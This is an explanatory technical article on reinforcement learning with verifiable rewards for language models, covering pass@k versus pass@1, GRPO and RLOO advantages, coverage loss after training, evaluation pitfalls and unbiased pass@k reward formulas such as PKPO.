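# Training language models for pass@k instead of pass@1 by changing group advantages

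## Pass@1, pass@k and how a group of samples becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as math problems with known results or coding problems with tests. The model answers the same problem several times, the program marks each answer right or wrong, and training adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the right ones more probable. Standard RLVR raises pass@1, the probability that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k training instead aims to raise the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It uses the same model and checker but changes each answer's advantage, the number that sets how strongly an update raises or lowers that answer's probability.

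### Two measures of one model

Take a single problem and let p be the probability that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@1 on that problem is simply p. For pass@k, draw k answers independently. All of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one is right with probability

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark score is the average of this quantity over all the problems. (Nobody knows p exactly, so in practice evaluators estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples, with a formula of its own.)

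*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, shows three test problems on which the model's single-sample success rates, p, were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With four attempts, the formula gives about 99.99%, 53% and 2%. The first problem had little room to improve, the second problem's success rate roughly triples, and the third's remains very low. With 100 attempts, the third reaches 39%.

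The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A solves half the problems every time and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem 10% of the time. A's pass@1 is 50% and B's is 10%. At 32 attempts, A still has 50%, because more attempts change nothing when p is 0 or 1, while B has 1 − 0.9^32, or 96.6%. B overtakes A at the seventh attempt. A training run that turned B into A would raise pass@1 by 40 points but leave the model unable to solve half the problems in any number of attempts.

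So pass@k depends on how success is spread over the problems, not just on the average pass@1. A third model that solved every problem half the time would match A's 50% at one attempt and reach 94% at four. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p grows, so for the same average pass@1, pass@k is higher when success is spread evenly across problems than when it is concentrated on a few.

Even with fixed weights, the best sampling temperature is different for pass@1 and pass@k. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word) is. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2, which is nearly deterministic, for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, which lowers the accuracy of any single sample but raises the chance that at least one of many is correct.

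### When k attempts count and when one does

Pass@k measures a real benefit when something can identify a correct answer among the k samples. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions as a task with a verifier and a system that can retry. A programmer with a test suite meets both conditions, as does anyone whose proofs go through a formal proof checker.

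Most of the benefit of drawing many samples depends on having a checker to choose among them. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the test problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when unit tests were used to choose among them, and 44.5% when the sample with the model's highest average log-probability per token was chosen instead. Without the tests, the gain over one sample fell from about 40 points to about 7. Chen and colleagues give code autocompletion as an everyday case where there are no tests to run and the user wants to see one suggestion. Pass@1 is the measure that matters there, and also when users cannot judge the answer to their question or when each attempt is expensive.

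Majority voting, which samples k answers and returns the most common one, falls between pass@1 and pass@k. It needs no checker, but the correct answer has to be the most common one, not just appear among the samples. For Model B, which is right 10% of the time, majority voting gives the right answer only if the wrong answers are so varied that none is more common than the correct one.

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, justify training for pass@k by saying that users typically prompt a model several times and look for a good response. That seems right for code but optimistic for most other uses. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give an argument that does not depend on how people use the finished model. On hard problems with no known solution, such as open targets in formal mathematics, training is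 also a search, because the model can learn from a correct answer only after it has sampled one. If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.005, a batch of eight contains a correct answer about 4% of the time. On that view, it is worth keeping the model's attempts varied during training even if people will eventually use it one answer at a time.

### From a checked answer to an update

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented language models, introduced the name RLVR. It used a verification function where earlier work had used a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict human ratings. The reward is usually 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. The expected reward on a problem is then p, and ordinary RLVR tries to raise the average of p over the training problems.

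The obstacle is that a verdict of right or wrong arrives only after the whole answer exists, and it contains no information about which weights to change. The policy gradient gets around this ("policy" is reinforcement learning's word for the model seen as a chooser of outputs). Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives to an answer y, and r(y) for the reward. The expected reward is the sum of π(y) r(y) over all possible answers, and only π(y) depends on the weights. Since the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), the gradient of the whole sum equals the average of

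r(y) ∇ log π(y)

over answers that the model itself samples. In practice: sample an answer, find the change in the weights that would make that answer likelier, and take a step in that direction in proportion to the reward. This is the REINFORCE method, and nobody has to differentiate the checker.

With 0/1 rewards, plain REINFORCE works badly. If seven of eight answers are correct, it makes all seven more likely, but the eighth contributes nothing because its gradient is multiplied by a reward of 0. The gradient estimates are also noisy. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline b from the reward and use the difference r − b, called the advantage, instead. An answer becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Any baseline that does not depend on the answer in question leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities of all answers sum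 to 1 whatever the weights are, so ∇ log π(y) averages to zero over the model's own samples. Such a baseline can also remove much of the noise.

A good baseline estimates how well the model usually does on this problem. PPO, for a long time the standard algorithm for this kind of training, learns that estimate with a value model, typically about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the value model and used the average reward of several answers to the same question as the baseline. The n answers to one problem in one training step form a group, of which c are correct. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) explains that each answer's reward helps to form the baseline for the others, and that averaging the n gradients further reduces the noise. Drawing several answers does take more sampling time.

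### The RLOO and GRPO advantages

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) takes the baseline for each answer from the other n − 1 answers:

advantage = reward − mean reward of the other answers.

With 0/1 rewards, every correct answer in the group gets an advantage of (n − c)/(n − 1), and every wrong one gets −c/(n − 1). Each answer's baseline does not depend on that answer, so the condition above holds and the average update points exactly along the gradient of p.

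Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that DeepSeekMath introduced, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If c of the n sampled answers are correct and rewards are 0 or 1, the mean reward is c/n and the standard deviation is √((c/n)(1 − c/n)). A correct answer therefore gets an advantage of √((n − c)/c), and a wrong one gets −√(c/(n − c)).

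Take n = 8 with one correct answer. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331. The correct answer gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, about −0.38. The same arithmetic fills in the rest:

| Correct answers c (of n = 8) | RLOO, correct | RLOO, wrong | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.14 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
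| 2 | +0.86 | −0.29 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.57 | −0.57 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.14 | −1.00 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Within each group the advantages sum to zero, so a lone success at +2.65 balances seven failures at −0.38. Both methods give a rare success more weight than a common one. GRPO exaggerates this because it divides by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers agree, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that this division in principle makes GRPO a biased estimate of the gradient of p, because the standard deviation varies from group to group. Subtracting the full group mean is harmless, since it only shrinks the RLOO advantage by a factor of (n − 1)/n.

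The exact advantages in a training log depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative to GRPO's loss function, mentions in passing. If a library divides by n − 1 inside the square root, +2.65 becomes +2.47. In the version of GRPO that scores only finished answers, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so when a slip in the last line makes an otherwise sound derivation wrong, the correct steps get the same advantage as the slip. The full objective also includes a clip, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, but neither is part of the advantage calculation.

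The first and last rows of the table matter most in practice. When all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model uses compute to generate eight answers and learns nothing from them. (GRPO implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who also train with eight answers per question, call this problem gradient vanishing in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*.

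Every group from model A is all right or all wrong, so A produces no training signal, and further RLOO or GRPO on the same problems would not improve it. Model B has a much lower pass@1, but more than half of its groups mix right and wrong answers and so produce a signal. Its groups are all wrong 43% of the time, have exactly one success 38% of the time, and have two successes 15% of the time. Larger groups help where p is small but above zero. DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per question, and at that size only about one in 850 of B's groups would be all wrong.

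### Pass@k as a training target

In both formulas, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether it is the only success in the group or one of seven; the other answers affect only the baseline and the scaling. Walder and Karkhanis identify this as the reason ordinary training optimizes pass@1 and puts individual accuracy ahead of the joint usefulness of a set of answers. Tang and colleagues observe that drawing more samples in ordinary training makes the gradient less noisy without changing the objective, whereas changing k in pass@k training does change it. Training for pass@k requires each answer's reward to depend on the other answers' results.

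Chen and colleagues took pass@k from 2019 work by Kulal and others on turning pseudocode into programs, and applied it to HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The idea of training for the best of several attempts is older than the recent literature suggests. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, trace it to a 2018 paper on program synthesis by Bunel and others, who maximized the expected reward of the best candidate program. Walder and Karkhanis cite a 2022 method that used the expected maximum reward to make an agent explore. For language models trained on checkable problems, pass@k became an explicit target in 2025. Tang and colleagues published a version in March in which the group size equals k, and in May Walder and Karkhanis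 extended it to any k up to the group size, so a group of eight samples can be used to train for pass@4.

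## Checking whether ordinary training has reduced what the model can solve

Training for pass@k makes most sense if ordinary RLVR has lowered the model's pass@k at large k. Comparing the trained model with its base model (the model before reinforcement learning) on the same problems, with many attempts at each, shows whether this has happened. A model's coverage is the share of problems it solves at least once in a large number of attempts. If the trained model scores higher than the base model with one attempt but lower with 256, it has lost coverage, which pass@1 alone would not reveal.

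### Estimating pass@k from a fixed set of samples

Evaluators draw n answers per problem, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. This is the estimator from the Codex paper. C(n, k) counts all the subsets of k answers, and C(n − c, k) counts those that contain only wrong answers, so the result is the share of subsets with at least one correct answer. Any k of the n answers amount to k independent attempts. Each subset therefore contains a correct answer with probability exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k, and so the estimate has no bias as long as n is at least k.

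Take n = 8, k = 4 and c = 2. There are 70 subsets of four answers, and 15 of them use only the six wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or 0.786. With a single correct answer it is 0.5, because that answer belongs to half of the subsets. Putting c/n in place of p in 1 − (1 − p)^k looks simpler, but for one success in eight it gives 0.41, and it is too low on average because the curve flattens as p grows. (For large n, software avoids the enormous binomial coefficients by multiplying together the terms 1 − k/i for i from n − c + 1 to n, which gives the same ratio.)

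Drawing more than k answers per problem and applying the formula gives a less noisy estimate of pass@k than drawing exactly k and checking whether any is right. Both estimates are correct on average, but with exactly k answers each problem contributes either 0 or 1. If p = 0.2, the true pass@4 is 0.59, and the standard deviation of the estimate on one problem is 0.49 with four samples and 0.31 with eight samples and the formula. On a benchmark of 30 such problems, the standard error of the average falls from about 9 points to about 6. The eight samples also yield the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 8. When k equals the number of samples n, however, the formula also returns only 0 or 1, so the last point on a published curve is often its noisiest.

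### Comparing the two curves

The base and trained models need the same prompts, checker, length limit and number of samples. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, drew 256 answers per problem at temperature 0.6 and plotted pass@k at every power of two up to 256. Their base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on about 7,500 competition problems from the MATH training set. Part of their result for GRPO, in percent:

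| k | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base | 64.5 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| AIME 2025, base | 7.4 | 16.0 | 26.4 | 36.9 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8 | 19.1 | 26.3 | 36.2 | 46.7 |

The trained model leads at small k, but the base model overtakes it by k = 8 on MATH-500 and by k = 16 on AIME 2025, a harder exam. An evaluator who reported only k = 1 and k = 4 would have seen only improvements. The trained model is the better choice for someone who samples four attempts per problem, but not for someone who samples 256, where the base model does better.

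### What can mislead

AIME 2025 has 30 problems. At k = 256 with 256 samples per problem, each problem counts as either solved or unsolved, so the fall from 53.3% to 46.7% means the model solved 14 problems instead of 16. A difference of two problems can be due to chance. On a benchmark this small, only a large gap or a consistent pattern across the pass@k curve should be given much weight.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also give a test for single problems. Suppose each model is sampled 256 times, and the base model gets no correct answers while the trained model gets c. If training had changed nothing, the chance that all c correct answers would come from the trained model is C(256, c)/C(512, c). For one correct answer this is 50%, so a single success is no evidence that a problem is newly solved. For five, the chance is about 3%. The same calculation applies to problems that only the base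 model solved. A simple extra control is to sample the base model twice and count how many problems are solved in one run but not the other.

Guessable answers inflate pass@k. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing reaches 99% at 16 attempts. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so a uniform guesser has a 0.001 chance of being right on each attempt, which gives a pass@k of 23% at 256 attempts and 64% at 1,024. Lucky guesses raise the score of a base model with scattered answers more than that of a trained model that keeps returning the same wrong number, and the difference looks as if training has reduced the range of problems the model can solve by reasoning. Reading a sample of the rare correct solutions helps distinguish reasoning from guessing, as does using tasks such as programming with thorough tests, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass.

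The rule for extracting an answer matters too. Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept a response if any boxed expression in it matches the reference. This raised the base model's scores on all their benchmarks, which suggests that stricter rules count some badly formatted but correct answers as failures. Some of RLVR's apparent gain is then a gain in presentation. (A lenient rule has its own cost, since a response with several boxed answers gets several chances.)

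A trained model usually gives less varied answers than its base at the same temperature, so part of a pass@k gap between them at large k may disappear if the trained model samples at a higher temperature. Comparing each model at its own best temperature for each k is fairer than fixing one value for both, though it takes more compute.

Finally, pass@k becomes less informative when k is very large. As k grows, it approaches 1 for every problem with p above zero, however small, so the score increasingly depends on whether the model could ever produce the answer. At k = 256, a problem with p = 0.01 already scores 92%. With thousands of attempts, guessing has more influence on the score, and few users will pay for that many.

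### Pass@k inversion

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026), Zhou calls the crossing "pass@k inversion" and measures it by the coverage change, which is the trained model's pass@256 minus the base model's. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, using groups of eight, and repeated the run with three random seeds. On the test problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 went from 69.1% to 68.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points across seeds.

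Overall coverage fell by only 0.8 points, while single-attempt accuracy more than doubled. All three seeds finished slightly below the base model in coverage, although pass@256 on MATH500 rose from 96.2% to 97.2%.

Zhou sorted 3,000 problems by the base model's success rate, p, and found a larger effect on "boundary" problems, where p is below 10% but pass@256 is above 40% (so p is between about 0.2% and 10%). GRPO lowered pass@256 on these problems by 39 points. To avoid circularity, Zhou labeled the problems using one set of base-model samples and measured pass@256 on another. Zhou also counted lost problems, meaning those that the base model solved and the trained model did not, and reported an average of 654 among the boundary problems but 201 among all problems. The paper does not explain how a subset could lose more problems than the whole set, so the evidence that the loss falls mainly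 on boundary problems is weaker than the 39-point drop suggests.

Zhou attributes the loss to a lack of correct samples. When each answer has a probability of p = 0.01 of being correct, a group of eight contains no correct answer 92% of the time. Such a group produces no update, while updates from other problems keep changing the same weights. The rare correct solution can become even rarer before training samples it often enough to reinforce it. Zhou did not track individual problems through training to check this, and presents the mathematical model behind the explanation as an idealization.

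Zhou tested a remedy called Per-Problem Base Anchoring. It samples eight answers to each problem from the frozen base model, and if none is correct, it replaces the GRPO loss on that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model. This raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%. Making the same replacement on a random 70% of problems gave a pass@256 of only 69.7% in a single run, so the choice of problems seems to matter.

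### How rewarding single answers can lose coverage

Under ordinary training with groups of eight, a problem with p = 0.5 yields a mix of right and wrong answers in 99% of its groups, while a problem with p = 0.01 does so in 8%. Nearly all the learning signal therefore comes from the easier problem.

Each update makes the sampled correct answers more likely. Since the probabilities of all answers sum to 1, other answers must lose probability, and those can include correct ones that the model did not sample. The favoured answers then appear more often in later groups and are reinforced again, which is called sharpening. Sharpening also affects the second problem, because both problems share the same weights and the second problem's own groups rarely produce updates that counteract it.

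Suppose p ends at 0.9 on the first problem and 0.0005 on the second. Average pass@1 has risen from 25.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 has fallen from 96% to 56%. The first problem was already almost certain to be solved within 256 attempts, so its higher p barely changes pass@256, while the second now has only about a 12% chance of being solved in that many attempts.

Ordinary RLVR does nothing to discourage this trade, because a small increase in p adds the same amount to pass@1 whatever the value of p. Differentiating 1 − (1 − p)^k shows that the effect on pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as large. At k = 256, that factor is 256 when p = 0, about 20 when p = 0.01 and practically zero when p = 0.5.

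Chen, Zheng and colleagues base their account of overtraining on this factor. If one of eight training answers is correct, the simplest estimate of p is 1/8, which puts pass@256 within about 10^−15 of 1. Further updates on that problem can add almost no coverage, but they still concentrate the model's probability on fewer answers. By this standard, overtraining begins at the start of an ordinary training run and makes up most of it.

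The estimate of 1/8 is high. A problem with p = 0.005 produces at least one success in eight attempts about 4% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 72%. Chen, Zheng and colleagues allow for this uncertainty in a second calculation, which starts from a uniform prior over p and averages the factor over the values of p that remain plausible. The expected benefit is then 8.73 for a problem with no successes, 0.27 for one success and under 0.01 for two or more. These values support a weaker version of the conclusion. Eight failures are also weak evidence that a problem is out of reach, because a problem with a pass@256 of 99% still gives eight wrong answers 87% of the time.

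Their training run is consistent with this account. Over 20 passes through the data, the share of updates going to problems with seven or eight correct answers out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, barely changed, going from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Similarly, in Zhou's control runs, stopping after 300 updates instead of 1,000 gave the same pass@1 of 25.0% but a higher pass@256 (70.2% instead of 68.4%).

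Stopping early is therefore the easiest remedy to try. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also propose a more selective one, Bayesian Boundary Gating, which weights each problem by its expected benefit and skips those with four or more successes in eight attempts. Its pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks, but it lost some single-attempt accuracy, scoring 37.1% on OlympiadBench, for instance, against 39.6% for GRPO. These results come from a single run of each method.

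### Which problems to train on

If easy problems do the damage, training on hard ones should help. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on all of their MATH problems, on the hard ones only, or on the easy ones only. They had first removed the problems that a trained model never solved. Pass@128 after 512 steps, in percent:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
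|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems roughly preserved coverage, while training on easy ones reduced it. Some of the gaps are about a point or less, but on all three benchmarks coverage was higher after training on hard problems. When that training continued to 2,048 steps, overall pass@k declined because the model could no longer solve some easier problems, even though it solved more of the problems the base model could not.

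Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to primacy bias, the tendency of a network to rely on what it learned first. They tested this on a small image classifier, where they could control the early learning. They first trained it on handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, then applied GRPO with a reward for the right label. Coverage shrank in these networks but not in networks that started GRPO from random weights. With only ten possible labels, though, pass@k in this test depends heavily on how widely the classifier spreads its guesses, so the result is weak evidence about mathematical reasoning.

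Their more relevant finding is that RLVR changes language models very little. They approximated each trained model by a straight-line extrapolation from its starting weights. The approximation was nearly exact for four models trained with reinforcement learning but failed badly for two models trained by imitating worked solutions. A model that stays so close to its starting point mostly improves at what it could nearly do already. This explains slow progress on hard problems better than it explains why a model stops solving problems it used to solve. Sharpening and forgetting are still needed to explain that loss.

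These results appear to conflict with Zhou's advice to shield a problem from training when eight base-model answers are all wrong. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that training only on problems whose current group has no successes raised pass@256 above the base model on the harder benchmarks. The difference in methods may explain the conflict. GRPO gets no training signal from an all-wrong group, so the model can drift on hard problems with little signal from those problems to correct it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues gave wrong answers a negative reward that still applies when the whole group is wrong, which makes the model less likely to repeat the failures it has just sampled. None of these papers compares the two approaches directly.

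### Group size

The number of answers per group also changes the loss, and more answers are not always better. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out how often an update on a problem takes place without the model having sampled a particular rare kind of correct answer. Let q be the probability of that rare kind, which forms part of p. The probability of such a miss is

(1 − q)^n − (p − q)^n − (1 − p)^n.

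The first term is the chance that none of the n answers is of the rare kind. The other two remove the all-correct and all-wrong groups, which produce no update. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.02, the probability is 48% for n = 2, 84% for n = 8, 52% for n = 32 and 8% for n = 128. It is highest for medium-sized groups, which are common in practice, because small groups often produce no update and large groups usually include the rare answer.

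Plyusov and colleagues found a similar dip when they trained Qwen2.5-7B at five group sizes and averaged over six math benchmarks:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO, n = 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO, n = 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| GRPO, n = 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO, n = 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| GRPO, n = 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| F-GRPO, n = 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

With the same base model and algorithm, coverage rose 4.5 points with groups of two and fell 6.4 points with groups of eight. Any report that GRPO reduces coverage should therefore include the group size.

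The formula does not fully explain the drop in pass@k. Losing one of several ways to solve a problem does not lower pass@k on that problem unless total p falls. The drop must therefore come from other problems, perhaps ones where the lost approach was the only one that worked. Plyusov and colleagues found that GRPO's pass@k also dropped on a maze task where every problem has exactly one correct answer, so the loss of alternative solutions cannot be the whole cause.

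The proposed remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − c/n)^γ, with γ = 0.5 as the suggested starting value. For n = 8, the factor is 0.94 when one answer is correct, 0.71 when four are and 0.35 when seven are. The advantage of a lone success therefore falls from +2.65 under GRPO to +2.47, while that of a lone failure among seven successes shrinks from −2.65 to −0.94. Problems that the model already solves nearly every time thus have much less influence on the weights, and the method needs no extra samples.

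At n = 8, F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3%, about level with the base model, and raised pass@1 by 1.3 points. Average math pass@256 improved in all nine combinations of three models and three training algorithms. But much of the benefit may come from smaller updates. When Plyusov and colleagues kept plain GRPO and lowered the learning rate to match F-GRPO's average step, pass@256 reached 69.2%, a gain of 5.1 points compared with F-GRPO's 6.2. GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the base model reached 72.0%, with pass@1 at 37.2%. If training has reduced coverage, it therefore makes sense to try a lower learning rate before a new advantage formula.

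### Runs where the trained model stays ahead

Some training runs show no loss at any k that the evaluators measured. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, were studying how to train on answers from an outdated copy of the model, and they report pass@k along the way. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO, an existing alternative called AGRO and their own method, GGPO, then drew 32 answers to each of 1,506 math problems. All three trained models beat the base at every k they tested (figures in percent, one training seed):

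| k | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 19.2 | 38.6 | 47.4 | 55.4 | 62.7 |
| GRPO | 42.6 | 56.1 | 61.4 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| AGRO | 45.1 | 57.4 | 62.0 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| GGPO | 46.6 | 60.9 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 73.9 |

With this many problems, a gap of 6.7 points at k = 32 is unlikely to be due to chance. Ordinary GRPO improved this model for anyone who will make at most 32 attempts under similar conditions. The result also rules out an early crossing like the one Chen, Zheng and colleagues found at k = 8 on MATH-500. Zhang and Zhang sampled at temperature 1.0 rather than 0.6, which may have helped the trained models keep their answers varied. They also used a different model family and training set, so the comparison does not show why the results differ.

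Thirty-two attempts per problem are a poor measure of the rarest successes. A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts has a 28% chance of being solved in 32 attempts and a 92% chance in 256, so a model could lose many such problems with only a modest effect on pass@32. In Zhou's runs, GRPO was still three points ahead of the base model at k = 64 but had fallen behind by k = 256, so an evaluation that stopped at 32 would have missed the crossing. In Zhang and Zhang's data, GRPO's lead shrinks from 23.3 points at k = 1 to 10.3 at k = 16 and 6.7 at k = 32. If it kept losing about 3.6 points with each doubling of k, it would disappear near k = 128, but the curves flatten as they rise, so the lead may not keep shrinking at that rate. Finding out whether it disappears would take a few hundred samples per problem from both models.

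## Computing an unbiased pass@k reward for each sample

Training for pass@k means following the gradient of 1 − (1 − p)^k instead of the gradient of p. Because p is unknown, the gradient has to be estimated from the n checked answers in the group. An estimate is unbiased if it equals the true gradient on average over many groups. Several formulas give unbiased estimates without a second model or extra samples. Each one replaces the n rewards in a group with n new numbers and leaves the rest of the training code unchanged.

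### What the factor in the gradient means

For one problem, the chain rule gives

∇ pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p.

The last factor, ∇p, is the direction that ordinary RLOO training follows. The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, which is the only case where one more correct answer changes whether the problem counts as solved. The leading k appears because any of the k attempts could be the one that solves the problem.

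With k = 4, the whole factor is 3.94 when p = 0.005, 2.92 when p = 0.1, 0.5 when p = 0.5 and 0.004 when p = 0.9.

*Beyond Accuracy*, a workshop paper by Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025), treats pass@k training as an ordinary policy gradient with new weights on the problems. Thrampoulidis and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, repeat the derivation and identify (1 − p)^(k−1) as the probability that k − 1 attempts all fail. This reweighting defines the target, but the weight still has to be estimated.

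Replacing p with c/n biases this weight, just as it biases the pass@k estimate. If a sampled answer is correct, c is at least 1, so with eight samples the estimated failure rate of a single attempt is at most 7/8. On a very hard problem, where the other attempts almost never succeed, (1 − p)^3 should be close to 1, but the estimate for a lone success is (7/8)^3, or about 0.67, which is about a third too low.

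### Rewards from all subsets of size k

Walder and Karkhanis avoid estimating p. Their method, Pass-at-k Policy Optimization (PKPO), gives each answer the reward

- k/n if it is correct,
- (k/n) · ρ(n − 1, c, k − 1) if it is wrong,

where ρ(n, c, k) = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is the estimator that evaluators use for pass@k. For a wrong answer, ρ(n − 1, c, k − 1) is therefore the share of ways to pick k − 1 companions from the other n − 1 answers that include at least one correct one.

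The proof starts from REINFORCE applied to the whole group. Since ρ(n, c, k) equals pass@k on average, multiplying it by the sum of ∇ log π(y) over all n answers gives an unbiased estimate of the pass@k gradient. ρ is an average over all subsets of size k, where a subset scores 1 if it contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the product splits into one term for each pair of a subset and an answer. If the answer is outside the subset, the subset's score does not depend on it, and the term averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline does. Dropping those terms leaves each answer with a reward equal to the number of subsets that contain it and score 1, divided by C(n, k).

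For n = 8 and k = 4, there are 70 subsets, and each answer belongs to 35 of them. A correct answer makes all 35 of its subsets successful, so it gets 35/70, or 0.5. A wrong answer has to rely on its companions:

- If c = 1, the correct answer is in 15 of the wrong answer's 35 subsets, so the wrong answer gets 15/70, or 0.21.
- If c = 2, 25 of the 35 succeed, which gives 0.36.
- If c = 4, 34 of the 35 succeed, which gives 0.49.

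A wrong answer gets a positive reward because each subset shares its score equally among its members. *RSPO* (2025), which derives its own pass@k training rule, calls this "hitchhiking". Walder and Karkhanis say that rewarding wrong answers encourages exploration. This seems doubtful, because subtracting a suitable baseline removes all reward from wrong answers without changing the average update. Any extra exploration must come from the pass@k target itself.

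The gradient depends on the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers. For a wrong answer, ρ(n − 1, c, k − 1) equals pass@(k − 1) on average, which is 1 − (1 − p)^(k−1). A correct answer therefore gets (k/n)(1 − p)^(k−1) more reward than a wrong one on average. Over n answers, this adds up to the factor k(1 − p)^(k−1) in the gradient. For example, with n = 8, k = 4 and p = 0.1, correct answers get 0.5 and wrong ones average 0.136. Eight times the difference is 2.92, which matches the gradient formula.

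A simpler unbiased method would split the eight answers into two sets of four and give each answer its set's score. If only one answer is correct, the three wrong answers in its set each get 0.5 after averaging over the two sets, and the other four get 0. Using all 70 subsets gives each wrong answer 0.21, which is its average score over all possible splits. The expected update is the same, but the choice of split no longer adds noise.

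### Why the group needs at least k samples

A group of eight samples cannot give an unbiased estimate of pass@9. The simplest example of this problem is estimating pass@2 from one sample. An estimator returns some number a if the sample is correct and b if it is wrong, so its expected value is ap + b(1 − p), where p is the probability that a sample is correct. This is linear in p, so it cannot equal pass@2, which is 2p − p², for every p.

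In general, a particular sequence of n right-or-wrong verdicts with c successes has probability p^c (1 − p)^(n−c), so the expected value of anything computed from the verdicts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. Pass@k is a polynomial of degree k, so an unbiased estimate needs at least k samples. Walder and Karkhanis get this result from a 1950 theorem of Kolmogorov's. The gradient also needs at least k samples, because comparing a correct answer with a wrong one uses one sample and leaves n − 1 to estimate (1 − p)^(k−1), which has degree k − 1.

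### Subtracting a baseline

The subset rewards are unbiased but noisy. If all eight answers are correct, each gets 0.5, and the update makes all eight more likely even though the group contains no information about what to change. Subtracting the group's average reward fixes this but introduces bias when k is above 1, because each answer affects the others' rewards as well as its own. Walder and Karkhanis propose two baselines that leave out the answer being scored.

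The leave-one-out method removes answer i, computes the subset rewards of the remaining n − 1 answers as if they were the whole group, and subtracts the average of those rewards from answer i's reward.

**Leave-one-out minus one** subtracts the best reward among the other k − 1 members of each subset that contains answer i. Walder and Karkhanis prefer this version and use it in their experiments.

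With 0/1 rewards, the second baseline has a simple effect. Adding a wrong answer never improves the best reward in a subset, so a wrong answer always gets exactly 0. A correct answer improves it only when the other k − 1 members are all wrong. It therefore gets

(k/n) · C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1).

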